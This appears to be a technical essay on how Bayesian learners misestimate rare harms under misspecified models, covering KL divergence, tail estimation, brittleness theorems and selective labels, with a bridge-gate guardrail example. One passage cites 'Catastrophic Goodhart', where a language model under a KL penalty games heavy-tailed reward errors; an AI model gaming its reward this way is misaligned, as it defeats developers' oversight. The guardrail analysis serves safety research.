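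If the true probability of a catastrophe is one in 10,000, a hypothesis that puts it at 1% and one that puts it at one in a million are both wrong by a factor of 100. If the two hypotheses agree on everything else, then after 1,000 observations the expected log odds correspond to about 9,000 to 1 in favour of the lower figure, and there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe has happened yet. Someone choosing between the two errors for safety reasons would usually prefer the higher figure.

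This asymmetry does not hold for every quantity a hypothesis might get wrong. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, work out its direction for several common families of distributions. For the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, log loss penalises overestimating the rate more than underestimating it by the same factor, which agrees with the table. The direction reverses for the spread of a normal distribution, where halving the standard deviation adds 0.81 nats to the expected log loss and doubling it adds 0.32. They also found that real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths scored better on log loss when shifted down than when shifted up by the same amount, which they attribute to the forecasts' long upper tail.

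A learner that chooses among normal distributions therefore favours wide ones. This may not be enough to make its estimates of rare events accurate, because the same standard deviation has to describe both the tails and the middle of the distribution, where most of the data lie.

### What log loss does rule out

As with the coin's edge, a hypothesis that assigns an event zero probability has an infinite loss the first time the event happens, and no later observation can bring the hypothesis back into consideration. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes this in terms of a "magic word" that one source of text can produce and another can't, so a single occurrence of the word identifies the source.

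A hypothesis that gives a catastrophe zero probability is refuted only when the catastrophe first occurs. Until then, it predicts slightly better than an otherwise identical hypothesis with the right probability. If the event happens on average once in 10,000 observations, there is a 37% chance that it doesn't occur in the first 10,000. Replacing zero with one in a billion prevents instant refutation and makes ordinary predictions almost no worse.

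Statisticians disagree about whether this sensitivity to tiny probabilities is desirable. Buchweitz and colleagues report that supporters of log loss think it encourages forecasters to consider every possible event carefully, while critics object to assigning arbitrary small probabilities just to avoid an infinite penalty. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) argues that Bayes' rule puts too much weight on the tails. It says that a learner using log loss has to specify the probabilities of rare events accurately, although people find these the hardest to judge. The paper therefore suggests that people with misspecified models may reasonably want an updating rule less sensitive to errors in the tails.

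In the running example, by contrast, Bayes' rule puts too little weight on the tail. Which effect we see depends on how small q is. The optimistic hypothesis would lose its lead if its harm probability fell below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, an underestimate by a factor of more than a billion. Models with thin tails easily produce numbers that small. A normal distribution gives a probability of about 10⁻²³ to values more than ten standard deviations from the mean, so a few such values can outweigh thousands of ordinary observations and pull the whole fit towards them. Log loss penalizes errors of this size heavily, but an underestimate by a factor of thousands or even millions adds little to the expected loss if the event is rare enough.

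### Fitting a normal distribution

In the running example, the learner had a hypothesis with the right harm probability but settled on another. Other learners may have no such hypothesis. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a learner whose hypotheses are all the normal distributions, with any mean and standard deviation. For any true distribution with finite variance, the best hypothesis by expected log loss is the normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The learner then uses that normal distribution to answer every other question, including how often extreme values occur.

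Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean is 2 × 10⁻⁹. By Chebyshev's inequality, the highest probability under any distribution is 1/36, about 1.4 × 10⁷ times as large. The distribution that reaches this limit has only three possible values: the mean, with a probability of 35/36, and one value six standard deviations away on each side. Owhadi and colleagues call the comparison "almost perversely extreme", since even a moderate sample would make it obvious that the data are not normal. They think it more plausible that a real distribution could look normal in the middle but have much fatter tails, which a sample of reasonable size might not reveal.

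In a milder case, 99.9% of observations come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining 0.1% come from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the mixture is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or 1.099, so the nearest normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.048, which is only 5% larger than that of the distribution that produces nearly all of the data.

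| Distance from the mean, in fitted standard deviations | Probability beyond it, fitted normal | Probability beyond it, truth | Truth divided by fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.07% | 11 |
| 6 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 270,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The fitted distribution slightly overestimates the probability of values two or three standard deviations out, because the rare values made it wider. At six standard deviations, it assigns a probability of one in 500 million to an event that happens about once in 1,900 observations. A sample of 1,000 observations would contain no value that far out 59% of the time.

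The total divergence is about 0.04 nats, twice that of the fair coin. On the 99.9% of observations that come from the narrower distribution, the excess loss is about 0.002 nats, and nearly all the rest comes from the wider one. If the learner also had a hypothesis with the right tails and an equally good description of the middle, it would switch to that hypothesis quickly, since 0.04 nats per observation adds up to 40 nats after 1,000 observations. The error persists with unlimited data only because every hypothesis in the set is a normal distribution. The optimistic hypothesis, by contrast, persists even when the set includes one with the right harm probability.

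### Tails and small divergences

Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) show in *What's in a ball?* that even a very small KL divergence between the true distribution and a model doesn't rule out a mistake about the general shape of the tail. They start with a model and ask which true distributions could lie within a given divergence of it. If a distribution with a heavier tail than the model's lies at any finite divergence from it, then another distribution with essentially the same tail lies as close to the model as we like.

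The mixture above suggests why. Suppose that a small share w of the observations comes from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest follow the model exactly. The mixture's divergence from the model is at most w times that of the heavy-tailed distribution alone, so we can make the mixture's divergence as small as we like by shrinking w. The heavy-tailed part still supplies nearly all of the values far enough from the centre, and the ratio of the true probability to the modelled one grows without limit as we move further out. This agrees with the formula for the smallest possible q, because ε/p grows without limit as events get rarer, even if ε is tiny.

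For a normal model, the main condition is that the true distribution has a finite variance. Many *power laws* meet this condition. Their tails shrink only like a fixed power of the distance, so they produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution. For models with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, such as the lognormal that insurers often use for losses, Kruse and colleagues find that every KL neighbourhood, however small, contains distributions with an infinite mean.

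Models designed for extremes have the same problem. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) starts from the distributions that statisticians fit to record floods and similar maxima, and looks for the highest tail probabilities within a fixed KL divergence. As events become more extreme, these worst-case probabilities fall much more slowly than the model's own. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) finds that a neighbourhood of any fixed size around the model contains distributions with heavier tails, under KL divergence and a wider family of related measures.

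A similar weakness appears in training language models with human feedback, where developers often use a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this penalty does not reliably prevent bad outcomes when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, and attributes the failure to "an inherent weakness of KL divergence". With such errors, the model can earn a very high reward without raising the divergence much, by giving slightly more probability to outputs that the reward function greatly overrates.

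These worst-case results show that a small divergence is compatible with a disastrous tail, but not how often the two occur together. Kruse and colleagues consider KL divergence too permissive for many models, because it forces an analyst to plan for distributions that are hardly believable. They compare it with stricter measures called α-divergences, which are too restrictive for a normal model. These allow only tails that are roughly normal and perhaps slightly wider, so using them amounts to assuming that the model has the right kind of tail. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) uses a closely related family to bound the probabilities of rare events. However, a Bayesian learner's posterior settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and that hypothesis may still be far from the truth by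 these stricter measures.

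## When does the nearest hypothesis get the rare event right?

A hypothesis cannot greatly underestimate an event's true probability p if its divergence ε from the truth is much smaller than p. If ε is one hundredth of p, the underestimate is at most about 14%. For a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 observations, guaranteeing that 14% bound requires a divergence of no more than 0.000001 nats, about 1/2,000 of the optimistic hypothesis's divergence.

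A learner can get this close if the truth is in its set. The fixed limit then applies to its total excess log loss relative to the truth, so the average excess per observation falls towards zero. Martin and Hong (2018), in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*, prove a similar result for infinite sets in which no single hypothesis has a positive prior probability. If the prior gives a total weight of at least about e^(−nε) to hypotheses within ε of the truth, the expected divergence of the learner's forecasts from the truth, averaged over the first n forecasts, is at most a constant multiple of ε. The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If the truth has a prior of one in a million, it takes 13.8 million observations to bring the limit on the average excess down to 0.000001 nats.

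When every hypothesis is false, no amount of data can bring the learner's forecast closer to the truth than the closest weighted average of its hypotheses. The harm probability can still be right, but for a different reason than when one of the hypotheses is true.

### Averages that the fit has to match

Many standard models, including the coin and the normal distribution, are *exponential families*. Each family has a few *sufficient statistics*, which are functions T₁(x), …, Tₖ(x) of an observation x, and its members have the form

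q(x) = h(x) · exp[ θ₁T₁(x) + … + θₖTₖ(x) − A(θ) ].

The parameters θ pick out one member, h(x) is the same for all members, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The coin has one sufficient statistic, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The normal distribution has two, x and x².

Writing E[Tⱼ] for the true average of Tⱼ, the expected log loss of a member is

A(θ) − θ₁E[T₁] − … − θₖE[Tₖ],

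plus a term that is the same for all members. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each θⱼ is zero, so ∂A/∂θⱼ equals E[Tⱼ]. But ∂A/∂θⱼ is also the average of Tⱼ under the hypothesis itself, which follows from differentiating the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. The nearest member, if there is one, therefore has the true average of every sufficient statistic.

This is why the nearest normal distribution has the right mean and variance. The matched averages also give some limits that hold even though the model is false. For example, by Chebyshev's inequality, which depends only on the mean and variance, the probability of a value six or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/36. Someone worried about the tail could use this limit instead of the model's figure, but it would be far too cautious for most purposes.

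We get a much better guarantee if one sufficient statistic, T, is 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The true average of T is then the overall probability of harm, so the nearest hypothesis gets that probability right, however badly it describes everything else.

In the running example, this means letting the learner adjust the optimistic hypothesis's harm probability separately. The best setting is the true value, one in 10,000, which reduces the hypothesis's total divergence from 0.00205 to 0.001 nats, against 0.003 for the cautious hypothesis. The learner then gets both the better description of ordinary data and the right harm probability. It settled on the wrong harm probability before only because that probability was part of the hypothesis that described everything else well. The learner can also learn the separate probability fairly quickly. If it starts with a uniform prior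 over that probability and sees k catastrophes in n observations, it forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 2). Two catastrophes in 20,000 observations give a forecast of 1.5 in 10,000.

### The right overall rate in the wrong places

An AI system that decides whether to block an action needs the probability of harm in the present context, which a model can get wrong even if it matches the overall rate. Suppose again that one kind of context comes up once in 10,000 observations and leads to harm half the time, and that harm never happens elsewhere. The overall rate is one in 20,000. A model with a single harm parameter and no way to tell contexts apart will settle on one in 20,000 everywhere. That is exactly right on average but 10,000 times too low in the dangerous context, so a rule that blocks actions when the model's probability of harm is above 1% would never block anything.

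The same derivation shows what would help. Let the log odds of harm in context c be a weighted sum of features f₁(c), …, fₖ(c), as in logistic regression, and let q(c) be the resulting harm probability. Setting the derivatives of the expected log loss to zero gives, for every feature,

E[ fⱼ(c) · (harm − q(c)) ] = 0,

where harm counts as 1 or 0. If a feature is 1 for every context, the overall rate is right. If a feature is 1 in some group of contexts and 0 elsewhere, the forecasts are right on average within that group. They can still be far too low for some members of the group if they are too high for others.

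Giving the dangerous context its own feature would therefore solve the problem, but someone has to know that it needs one. If every context gets its own feature, many contexts will have too little data. With 10,000 equally common contexts and 10,000 observations, about 37% of the contexts will never have come up, and the learner's forecasts for them will depend entirely on its prior. Grouping contexts more broadly provides more data per group, but then the guarantee covers only the average over each group.

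### Divergences that limit the error

KL divergence allows large errors about rare events because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio p/q. Other divergences grow faster. The *χ² divergence* (pronounced "chi-squared") is

χ² = Σ [p(x) − q(x)]² / q(x).

Write P(A) for the true probability of an event A and Q(A) for its probability under the hypothesis. The difference P(A) − Q(A) is the sum of p(x) − q(x) over the outcomes in A. If we write each term as [p(x) − q(x)]/√q(x) times √q(x), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

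P(A) ≤ Q(A) + √(χ² · Q(A)).

The *Rényi divergence* of order a is D = ln[Σ p(x)ᵃ q(x)¹⁻ᵃ]/(a − 1). For orders above 1, a similar argument with Hölder's inequality gives

P(A) ≤ (e^D · Q(A))^((a−1)/a).

As a approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence and the exponent goes to zero, so the bound becomes useless. As a grows, the exponent approaches 1, and the upper bound on the true probability approaches e^D times the probability under the hypothesis. The next table applies these bounds to an event whose probability under the hypothesis is one in a billion.

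| Divergence known to be at most 0.001 | Highest possible true probability |
|---|---|
| KL | 1 in 10,500 |
| χ² | 1 in a million |
| Rényi, order 10 | 8 in a billion |
| Rényi, infinite order | 1.001 in a billion |

In the running example, the optimistic hypothesis's wrong harm probability adds only 0.001 nats to its KL divergence, but it adds (10⁻⁴)²/10⁻⁹, or about 10, to its χ² divergence. With a χ² of 10, the bound allows a true harm probability of about one in 10,000, which is the actual value. The contrast is even larger for the normal distribution fitted to data with a few wide outliers. Its KL divergence from the truth was 0.04 nats, but its χ² divergence is infinite, as is its Rényi divergence for every order above about 1.01.

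These bounds help only if we know that the stronger divergence is small. The posterior concentrates on hypotheses with a small KL divergence, which doesn't guarantee that the stronger one is small too. The learner also can't easily rank hypotheses by χ² instead. Unlike expected log loss, the χ² divergence contains the square of the true probability, so the learner can't estimate it by averaging a hypothesis's losses over the data. Even someone who knew all the true probabilities would miss the harm event's contribution of 10 if they estimated χ² from a sample that didn't include the event.

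We can guarantee a limit on the underestimate by setting a minimum probability of harm in every hypothesis. If that minimum is one in a million, no hypothesis can underestimate a one-in-10,000 risk by more than a factor of 100. Even if harm is impossible, this minimum adds only about 0.000001 nats of log loss per observation. But in a context where the true risk is 50%, it allows an underestimate by a factor of 500,000. A minimum high enough to be useful there would produce false alarms everywhere else.

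### Flexible models and the tail index

If the trouble comes from a poor set of hypotheses, a richer set might fix it. Statisticians often use flexible *mixture models*, which describe the data's distribution as a weighted sum of many simple curves, called kernels, with different centres and widths. In *On Posterior Consistency of Tail Index for Bayesian Kernel Mixture Models*, Li, Lin and Dunson (2015) asked whether Bayesian learners using such models can correctly estimate how heavy a tail is, as measured by the *tail index* α. If the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like x^(−α), a smaller α means a heavier tail. A normal distribution's tail falls faster than any power of x, so its tail index is infinite.

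Many popular mixture models fail this test. When the number of kernels is finite, the kernel with the slowest-falling tail determines the tail of the mixture, and changing a kernel's centre or width doesn't change its tail index. Every hypothesis in the set therefore has the same index, even if the learner doesn't know how many kernels there are. A mixture of normal curves always has an infinite index. Heavy-tailed kernels replace this with another fixed value, which is right only if the modeller happened to choose correctly.

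Even infinitely many kernels usually don't solve the problem, although their centres and widths can spread out without limit. The usual prior for such mixtures is the *Dirichlet process*, which draws the centres and widths from a base distribution and gives them random weights. Li and colleagues prove that the tail index still takes a single value for almost every choice of base distribution. Their proof leaves open only base distributions whose tails, for both centres and widths, shrink about as slowly as 1/ln x. It covers the standard version with normal kernels.

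That same standard version is known to be *weakly consistent* even for some true distributions with very heavy tails, which means that the probability it assigns to exceeding any fixed threshold converges to the right value as data accumulate. The richer set therefore helps with a particular event once that event has happened often enough. But the learner can't extrapolate to events more extreme than those it has seen.

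Suppose the true probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for all x above 1. The largest of 10,000 observations will typically be around 100, and the true probability of exceeding 1,000 is one in a million. If the widest kernel in a fitted mixture is centred near zero, with a standard deviation of 100 and a weight of one in 1,000, the mixture puts the probability of exceeding 1,000 below 10⁻²⁶. Averaging over the posterior can raise this figure greatly, because the learner allows for kernels it hasn't needed yet, some of them very wide. But the index of the resulting tail comes from the prior rather than the data.

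Li and colleagues also describe a model that succeeds. Its kernels are Pareto distributions, which are exact power laws, and each has its own index. The heaviest kernel sets the index of the whole mixture, so the model gives that kernel a separate parameter and requires all the others to have lighter tails. The posterior then finds the true index under three main conditions:

- The truth is itself a suitable mixture of power laws, dominated far out by a single one. A tail probability of 1/(2x) + 1/(2x²) qualifies, but 2/x − 1/x² doesn't, because it would need a negative weight.
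- The prior gives little weight to kernels whose index is only slightly larger than that of the heaviest kernel.
- The heaviest kernel has a minimum weight and a maximum index, which the modeller relaxes slowly as the sample grows.

The last condition is strict. Under one set of limits the paper suggests, a learner with 10,000 observations has to give the heaviest kernel at least 48% of the weight and an index of at most 3.0. With a million observations, the limits are still 42% and 3.7. The first condition means that the learner's hypotheses can come arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence. So the result shows that a learner with the right kind of model can get the tail right, but not that a learner will do so when all its hypotheses are some distance from the truth.

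### The brittleness theorem

Owhadi and colleagues proved that, for one common meaning of "close", no degree of closeness to the truth guarantees that a model will estimate a quantity accurately. They start with a model and a prior, then let each hypothesis change by a total variation distance of up to α, so that no event's probability changes by more than α. For most models of continuous data and any α above zero, such changes can bring the posterior estimate of a chosen quantity as close as we like to either the highest or the lowest value the prior allowed, if the data are recorded precisely enough. This is true whatever the data are, and collecting more doesn't help. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, point out that the quantity can be the probability of an event of interest, which would include a harm probability.

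Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, give a simple example of how this happens. A learner estimates a parameter between 0 and 1 from four observations, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, generated with a true value of 0.30. The posterior mean is 0.26. Suppose every hypothesis with a parameter below 0.99 now has a tiny notch cut in its density curve at each of the four observed values, so that its density there is zero. The notches can be so narrow that the hypotheses hardly change in total variation. But the data now rule out all the notched hypotheses, and the posterior mean jumps above 0.99, even though under a parameter of 0.99 the chance of four observations no larger than 0.40 is about 10⁻³⁸.

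A second theorem assumes not closeness but partial knowledge, where learners have specified only finitely many features of the prior, such as how the first k moments (the averages of x, x² and so on) are distributed. In an example with values between 0 and 1, the prior estimate of the mean is 1/2, but a single observation can move the posterior estimate to at least 0.9 for some prior with the specified features. Owhadi and colleagues' formula guarantees this if k is 1 and the observation is accurate to about 10⁻⁶. If k is 5, the guarantee requires an accuracy of about 10⁻²³, which no instrument has. They say that this form of brittleness disappears at any fixed accuracy once the prior specifies enough moments.

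They also describe several cases as robust. One is a problem with finitely many outcomes. For example, a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If someone draws a coin and gets ten heads in a row, the probability that it is the odd coin is 91%. If the supposedly fair coins really land heads 49% of the time, the right answer is 92.5%, so the error changes the answer only slightly. Inference is also robust when only finitely many features of the distribution are unknown, or when the truth is in the set of hypotheses, the parameters are bounded and the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood. Rounding continuous data coarsely enough also helps, but then we learn less from them. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* treats it as an open question whether coarsened posteriors, which require the model to match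 the data only approximately, are robust in general.

### Is the theorem's notion of closeness too weak?

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the mathematics but argue that it has little bearing on Bayesian inference in practice. They say nobody could know where to put the notches before seeing the data or would believe in them afterwards. They also think total variation distance admits far too many models, since a model that rules out the exact values observed can be at distance zero from the original. A few months later, the statistician Larry Wasserman wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013) that he still considered the brittleness results unanswered.

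Owhadi and colleagues reply that a Bayesian sensitivity analysis normally looks for the worst model after seeing the data. They also show that deep notches aren't necessary. In one of their examples, the learner estimates the probability that a value exceeds 3/4, and the highest prior estimate is 1/2. If the hypotheses may differ from a reference distribution by a factor of up to γ at each observed value, the highest posterior estimate from n precise observations is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). With γ = 1.01, a difference of 1%, this is 88% after 100 observations and practically 100% after 1,000, because small advantages compound as they do in the log odds. But the changes still have to be in the right places, so this only partly answers the objection.

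Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, explains why the choice of distance matters. Total variation limits the error summed over all the data that might have occurred, but the posterior uses only the likelihoods of the data that did occur. If we instead require the likelihoods to be close for every possible data set, averaging over the prior, a small change in the model can produce only a small change in the posterior. The bound on that change is inversely proportional to the probability the learner gave to its data, so it weakens as evidence accumulates. Sprungk concludes that Bayesian inference itself becomes more sensitive to such changes as the posterior concentrates.

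KL divergence would not exclude the notches, as one commenter guessed in the forum thread *Comments on “When Bayesian Inference Shatters”?*. If a notch takes a region with probability one in a million and makes it a billion times less likely, the divergence is only about 0.00002 nats. For the same reason, KL divergence barely penalizes the optimistic hypothesis for underestimating the probability of harm. But the objection about notches doesn't apply to the optimistic hypothesis, because someone could write that hypothesis down before seeing any data.

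The prior can also cause instability. Christian Hennig, commenting on a 2015 post by Owhadi and colleagues, objected that some of their examples use priors that give no weight to the neighbourhood of the truth, and that a sensible Bayesian would avoid such priors. They agreed for cases where the truth is in the set and the parameters are bounded. But when the truth is missing, they replied, even a smooth and reasonable-looking prior is unstable, because adding a tiny weight on the truth changes where the posterior ends up. This instability helps if someone can think of the missing hypothesis. In the running example, if we add the true hypothesis with a prior of one in a million, it gains 0.00205 nats per observation on the optimistic hypothesis. On average it catches up after about 6,700 observations, and the forecast harm probability eventually rises from one in a billion to one in 10,000.

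Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2023), in *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference*, give a more realistic example, with no notches. They compare a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, and choose the widths so that the curves look almost the same. They fit both to 1,000 observations, 90% of them from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% from one centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The two models give very different forecasts. The nearest normal distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.0, twice that of the main group, because it has to match the overall mean and variance. Jewson and colleagues conclude that ordinary Bayesian updating can be expected to give stable answers only when the analyst is sure about the tails.

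## What happens when harm is missing from the data?

In the running example, each recorded catastrophe was strong evidence for the cautious hypothesis. If the data cannot show harm, that evidence never arrives. The cost of underestimating the harm probability, already small for a rare event, falls to zero, and KL divergence puts no limit on the error. This can happen in three situations:

- The data have no entry for harm. A factory's records might list its output and emissions but nobody's health.
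- Harm arises only in contexts, or after actions, that the data don't include.
- A guardrail blocks risky actions, so nobody sees what they would have led to.

### Hypotheses that agree on every record

Suppose a hypothesis gives probability q(x) to a recorded observation x, and probability r(x) to harm when x occurs. If nobody records harm, the likelihood contains only q(x), because the two cases add back up to it:

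q(x) · r(x) + q(x) · [1 − r(x)] = q(x).

Two hypotheses with the same q but different r therefore have the same likelihood on any data, so their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds. A learner that gives equal prior probability to a 50% chance of harm and a one-in-a-million chance will forecast about a 25% chance of harm, whether it has seen one observation or a billion.

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, use the term *observationally equivalent* for hypotheses like these. They also describe what happens when hypotheses agree only in part. We can split each hypothesis into a part φ that determines the recorded data and a part λ, such as the harm probability, that doesn't affect them. The data change the probabilities of φ, but for any given φ they leave the probabilities of λ where the prior put them:

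P(λ | data) = Σ P(λ | φ) · P(φ | data),

where the sum runs over the possible values of φ. The data can still shift λ indirectly if the prior links it to φ. According to *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020), many models used in practice contain such a link.

Bengio and colleagues allow for unrecorded harm in their guardrail proposal. The learner predicts the next state of the world, and a separate rule, perhaps produced by a language model, gives the probability that this state is harmful. They acknowledge that the rule may be unreliable. Data about the states alone won't correct its errors. Their convergence theorem for i.i.d. data assumes that no two hypotheses give the same probabilities to all observations, which excludes exact ties. Their results for dependent data don't need this assumption.

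### A bridge that has carried only light loads

If a cautious hypothesis fits the recorded data exactly as well as its rival, it keeps its share of the posterior. But such ties are rare when all the hypotheses are false, and a small difference in fit that has nothing to do with harm can determine which one the posterior favors.

Suppose a bridge has never carried more than 30 tonnes, and a 45-tonne lorry would have a 50% chance of breaking it. The cautious hypothesis gets this risk right, while the optimistic one puts it at one in a million. Both correctly say that loads up to 30 tonnes are safe, and both misjudge vehicle speeds by the same amount, so neither is true. Their only other difference is that the optimistic hypothesis correctly puts lorries at 20% of the traffic, while the cautious one overestimates their share by about 1.3 percentage points.

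Because of that mistake, the cautious hypothesis loses about 0.0005 nats per vehicle. The table shows the result if the two hypotheses start with equal odds and the log odds take their expected values.

| Vehicles recorded | Log odds for the optimistic hypothesis | Posterior of the cautious hypothesis | Forecast risk for a 45-tonne lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 7.6% | 3.8% |
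| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 42,000 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 2 in a billion | 1 in a million |

After 40,000 vehicles, the learner's odds that the bridge is strong are about 500 million to 1, based only on a count of lorries. By then, chance typically shifts the log odds by about six in either direction, which is too little to change the outcome. If the optimistic hypothesis had been wrong about the lorries instead, the learner would have become just as certain that the bridge was weak.

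If the true hypothesis were in the set, no other hypothesis could keep an advantage over it, and this particular error would disappear. Separating the harm probability from everything else also helps. In the running example, suppose the learner combines each estimate of the lorry share with each estimate of the bridge's strength and gives the four resulting hypotheses equal priors. The traffic data then settle the lorry share but don't change the even odds on the bridge's strength, so the forecast risk stays at 25%. In the notation above, λ is now independent of φ in the prior.

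But a learner that always kept λ independent of φ could never learn about danger from safe observations. Engineers estimate a bridge's strength from how it bends under light loads, which works because their theory of materials links bending to strength. The link between lorry counts and strength exists only because of how someone happened to group assumptions into hypotheses. Bayes' rule treats both links the same way, and when a hypothesis describes a large part of the world, it may be hard to tell which links are justified.

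### Contexts and actions that never came up

The bridge learner goes wrong about a load outside its data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the general form of the problem for a learner that chooses its own actions. They show that its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that minimise a weighted KL divergence,

K = Σ s(a) · KL(truth ‖ hypothesis, given action a),

where s(a) is how often the learner takes action a. (In their full version, the weights also depend on what the learner observes before acting.) An action that the learner never takes has zero weight. As they point out, the divergence then places no restriction on beliefs about its outcome, beyond the limits of the set of hypotheses itself.

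One of their examples is a seller who can charge a price of 2 or 10. True sales average 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price. The seller assumes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The model is misspecified because matching both averages would need a = 42 and b = 4, which are outside those ranges. While the seller charges only 10, every hypothesis with a − 10b = 2 fits perfectly, with a divergence of zero. But these hypotheses predict sales of 26.8 to 30 units at the low price, below the true average of 34.

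This seller would soon find out by trying the low price, because even the most pessimistic of these hypotheses predicts that it will bring in more than twice as much money. A learner has no such reason to test an action that its hypotheses predict will do worse than the alternatives. If they predict that a dangerous action will do best, testing it may cause a catastrophe.

Data from familiar contexts can be enough for unfamiliar ones if the model is right. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study the case where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. When the model contains the true relation and the old data pin down all its parameters, fitting it to those data by maximum likelihood works as well on the new inputs as any method could, up to a constant factor.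 This holds even if some of the new inputs never appeared in the old data.

With a misspecified model, the same method can settle on the wrong answer no matter how much data it has. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that such a model may fit well only in some regions of the inputs, and the fit favours the regions that supplied most of the data. The usual correction weights each old observation by how much more common its input will be in future. If a context made up one in 10,000 of the old observations but will make up half of the new ones, each old observation from it gets a weight of 5,000. Ge and colleagues' guarantee requires these weights to stay below some fixed limit. If a context never occurred in the old data, the correction has no observations of it to weight.

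In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger launched at about 31°F (−1°C), and a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), so estimating the risk required this kind of extrapolation. Seal damage had been more common in cooler weather, which was a warning. But the estimate of how much the risk would rise over the next 22 degrees Fahrenheit depended on which curve an analyst chose to extend, and no earlier launch could test that choice.

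### When the guardrail hides the outcome

A decision can also remove outcomes from the data, which statisticians call the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of courts, which can't observe what a detained defendant would have done on bail, and banks, which never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Similarly, when a guardrail blocks an AI system's actions because the learner's forecast of harm is high, the data never show whether those actions would have caused harm.

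The direct effect is to preserve excessive caution. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example that can be read as a lending problem. Every applicant would repay, and 90% belong to one group and 10% to another. The model has a single parameter, and any setting that raises the forecast for one group lowers it for the other. The permitted settings can favour the smaller group but never the larger one. With complete data, the best setting forecasts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. But if the lender starts with any setting that favours the smaller group, it lends only to that group and sees only those applicants repay. Retraining on these data pushes the parameter to its maximum. The lender becomes as sure as the model allows that the larger group will default, so it never lends to them and never learns that they would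 repay.

Censoring can also lead to harm blindness, because it removes the data that could refute the optimistic hypothesis. Suppose a computer controls a gate at the bridge and turns away any vehicle with a forecast risk above 1%. At first it forecasts a 25% risk for a 45-tonne lorry and keeps the gate shut. Lighter traffic keeps adding evidence for the optimistic hypothesis, at 0.0005 nats per vehicle. After about 7,800 vehicles on average, the posterior probability of the cautious hypothesis falls below 2%, the forecast risk for the lorry falls below 1%, and the gate opens, even though the computer has gathered no data on heavy loads.

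If the bridge then collapses, the learner updates too late to prevent it. If a beam only cracks and engineers can repair it, the crack multiplies the odds in favour of the cautious hypothesis by 500,000, and the gate shuts again. But light traffic continues to lower those odds. If heavy lorries are always waiting, the gate reopens after about another 25,000 vehicles and stays open until the next crack. The learner repeats the mistake even though it records every failure, because a working guardrail prevents the only observations that could keep the cautious hypothesis ahead.

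Permitted actions sometimes supply the missing information. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a learner chooses among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward, and a reward above a threshold counts as harm. Since every action's reward depends on the same list, the reward from a permitted action is also evidence about a blocked one. This gives the learner a good chance of judging blocked actions correctly, but it has the advantage that the true list is among its 1,024 hypotheses. The bridge learner also applies evidence from permitted actions to blocked ones, but in its case this causes the error.

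Another option is to bring in information from outside the data. Valdrighi and colleagues ask for a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a good outcome in each rejected case, then train the model on an upper bound for the worst loss within those limits. After one round of training, the model's distance from the one that complete data would have produced is at most proportional to the gap between the limits, averaged over all cases with accepted ones counted as zero. In their lending simulations, the method came close to the results with complete data. But someone has to supply the limits, and without outside knowledge they are 0 and 1, which don't rule out any probability of harm.

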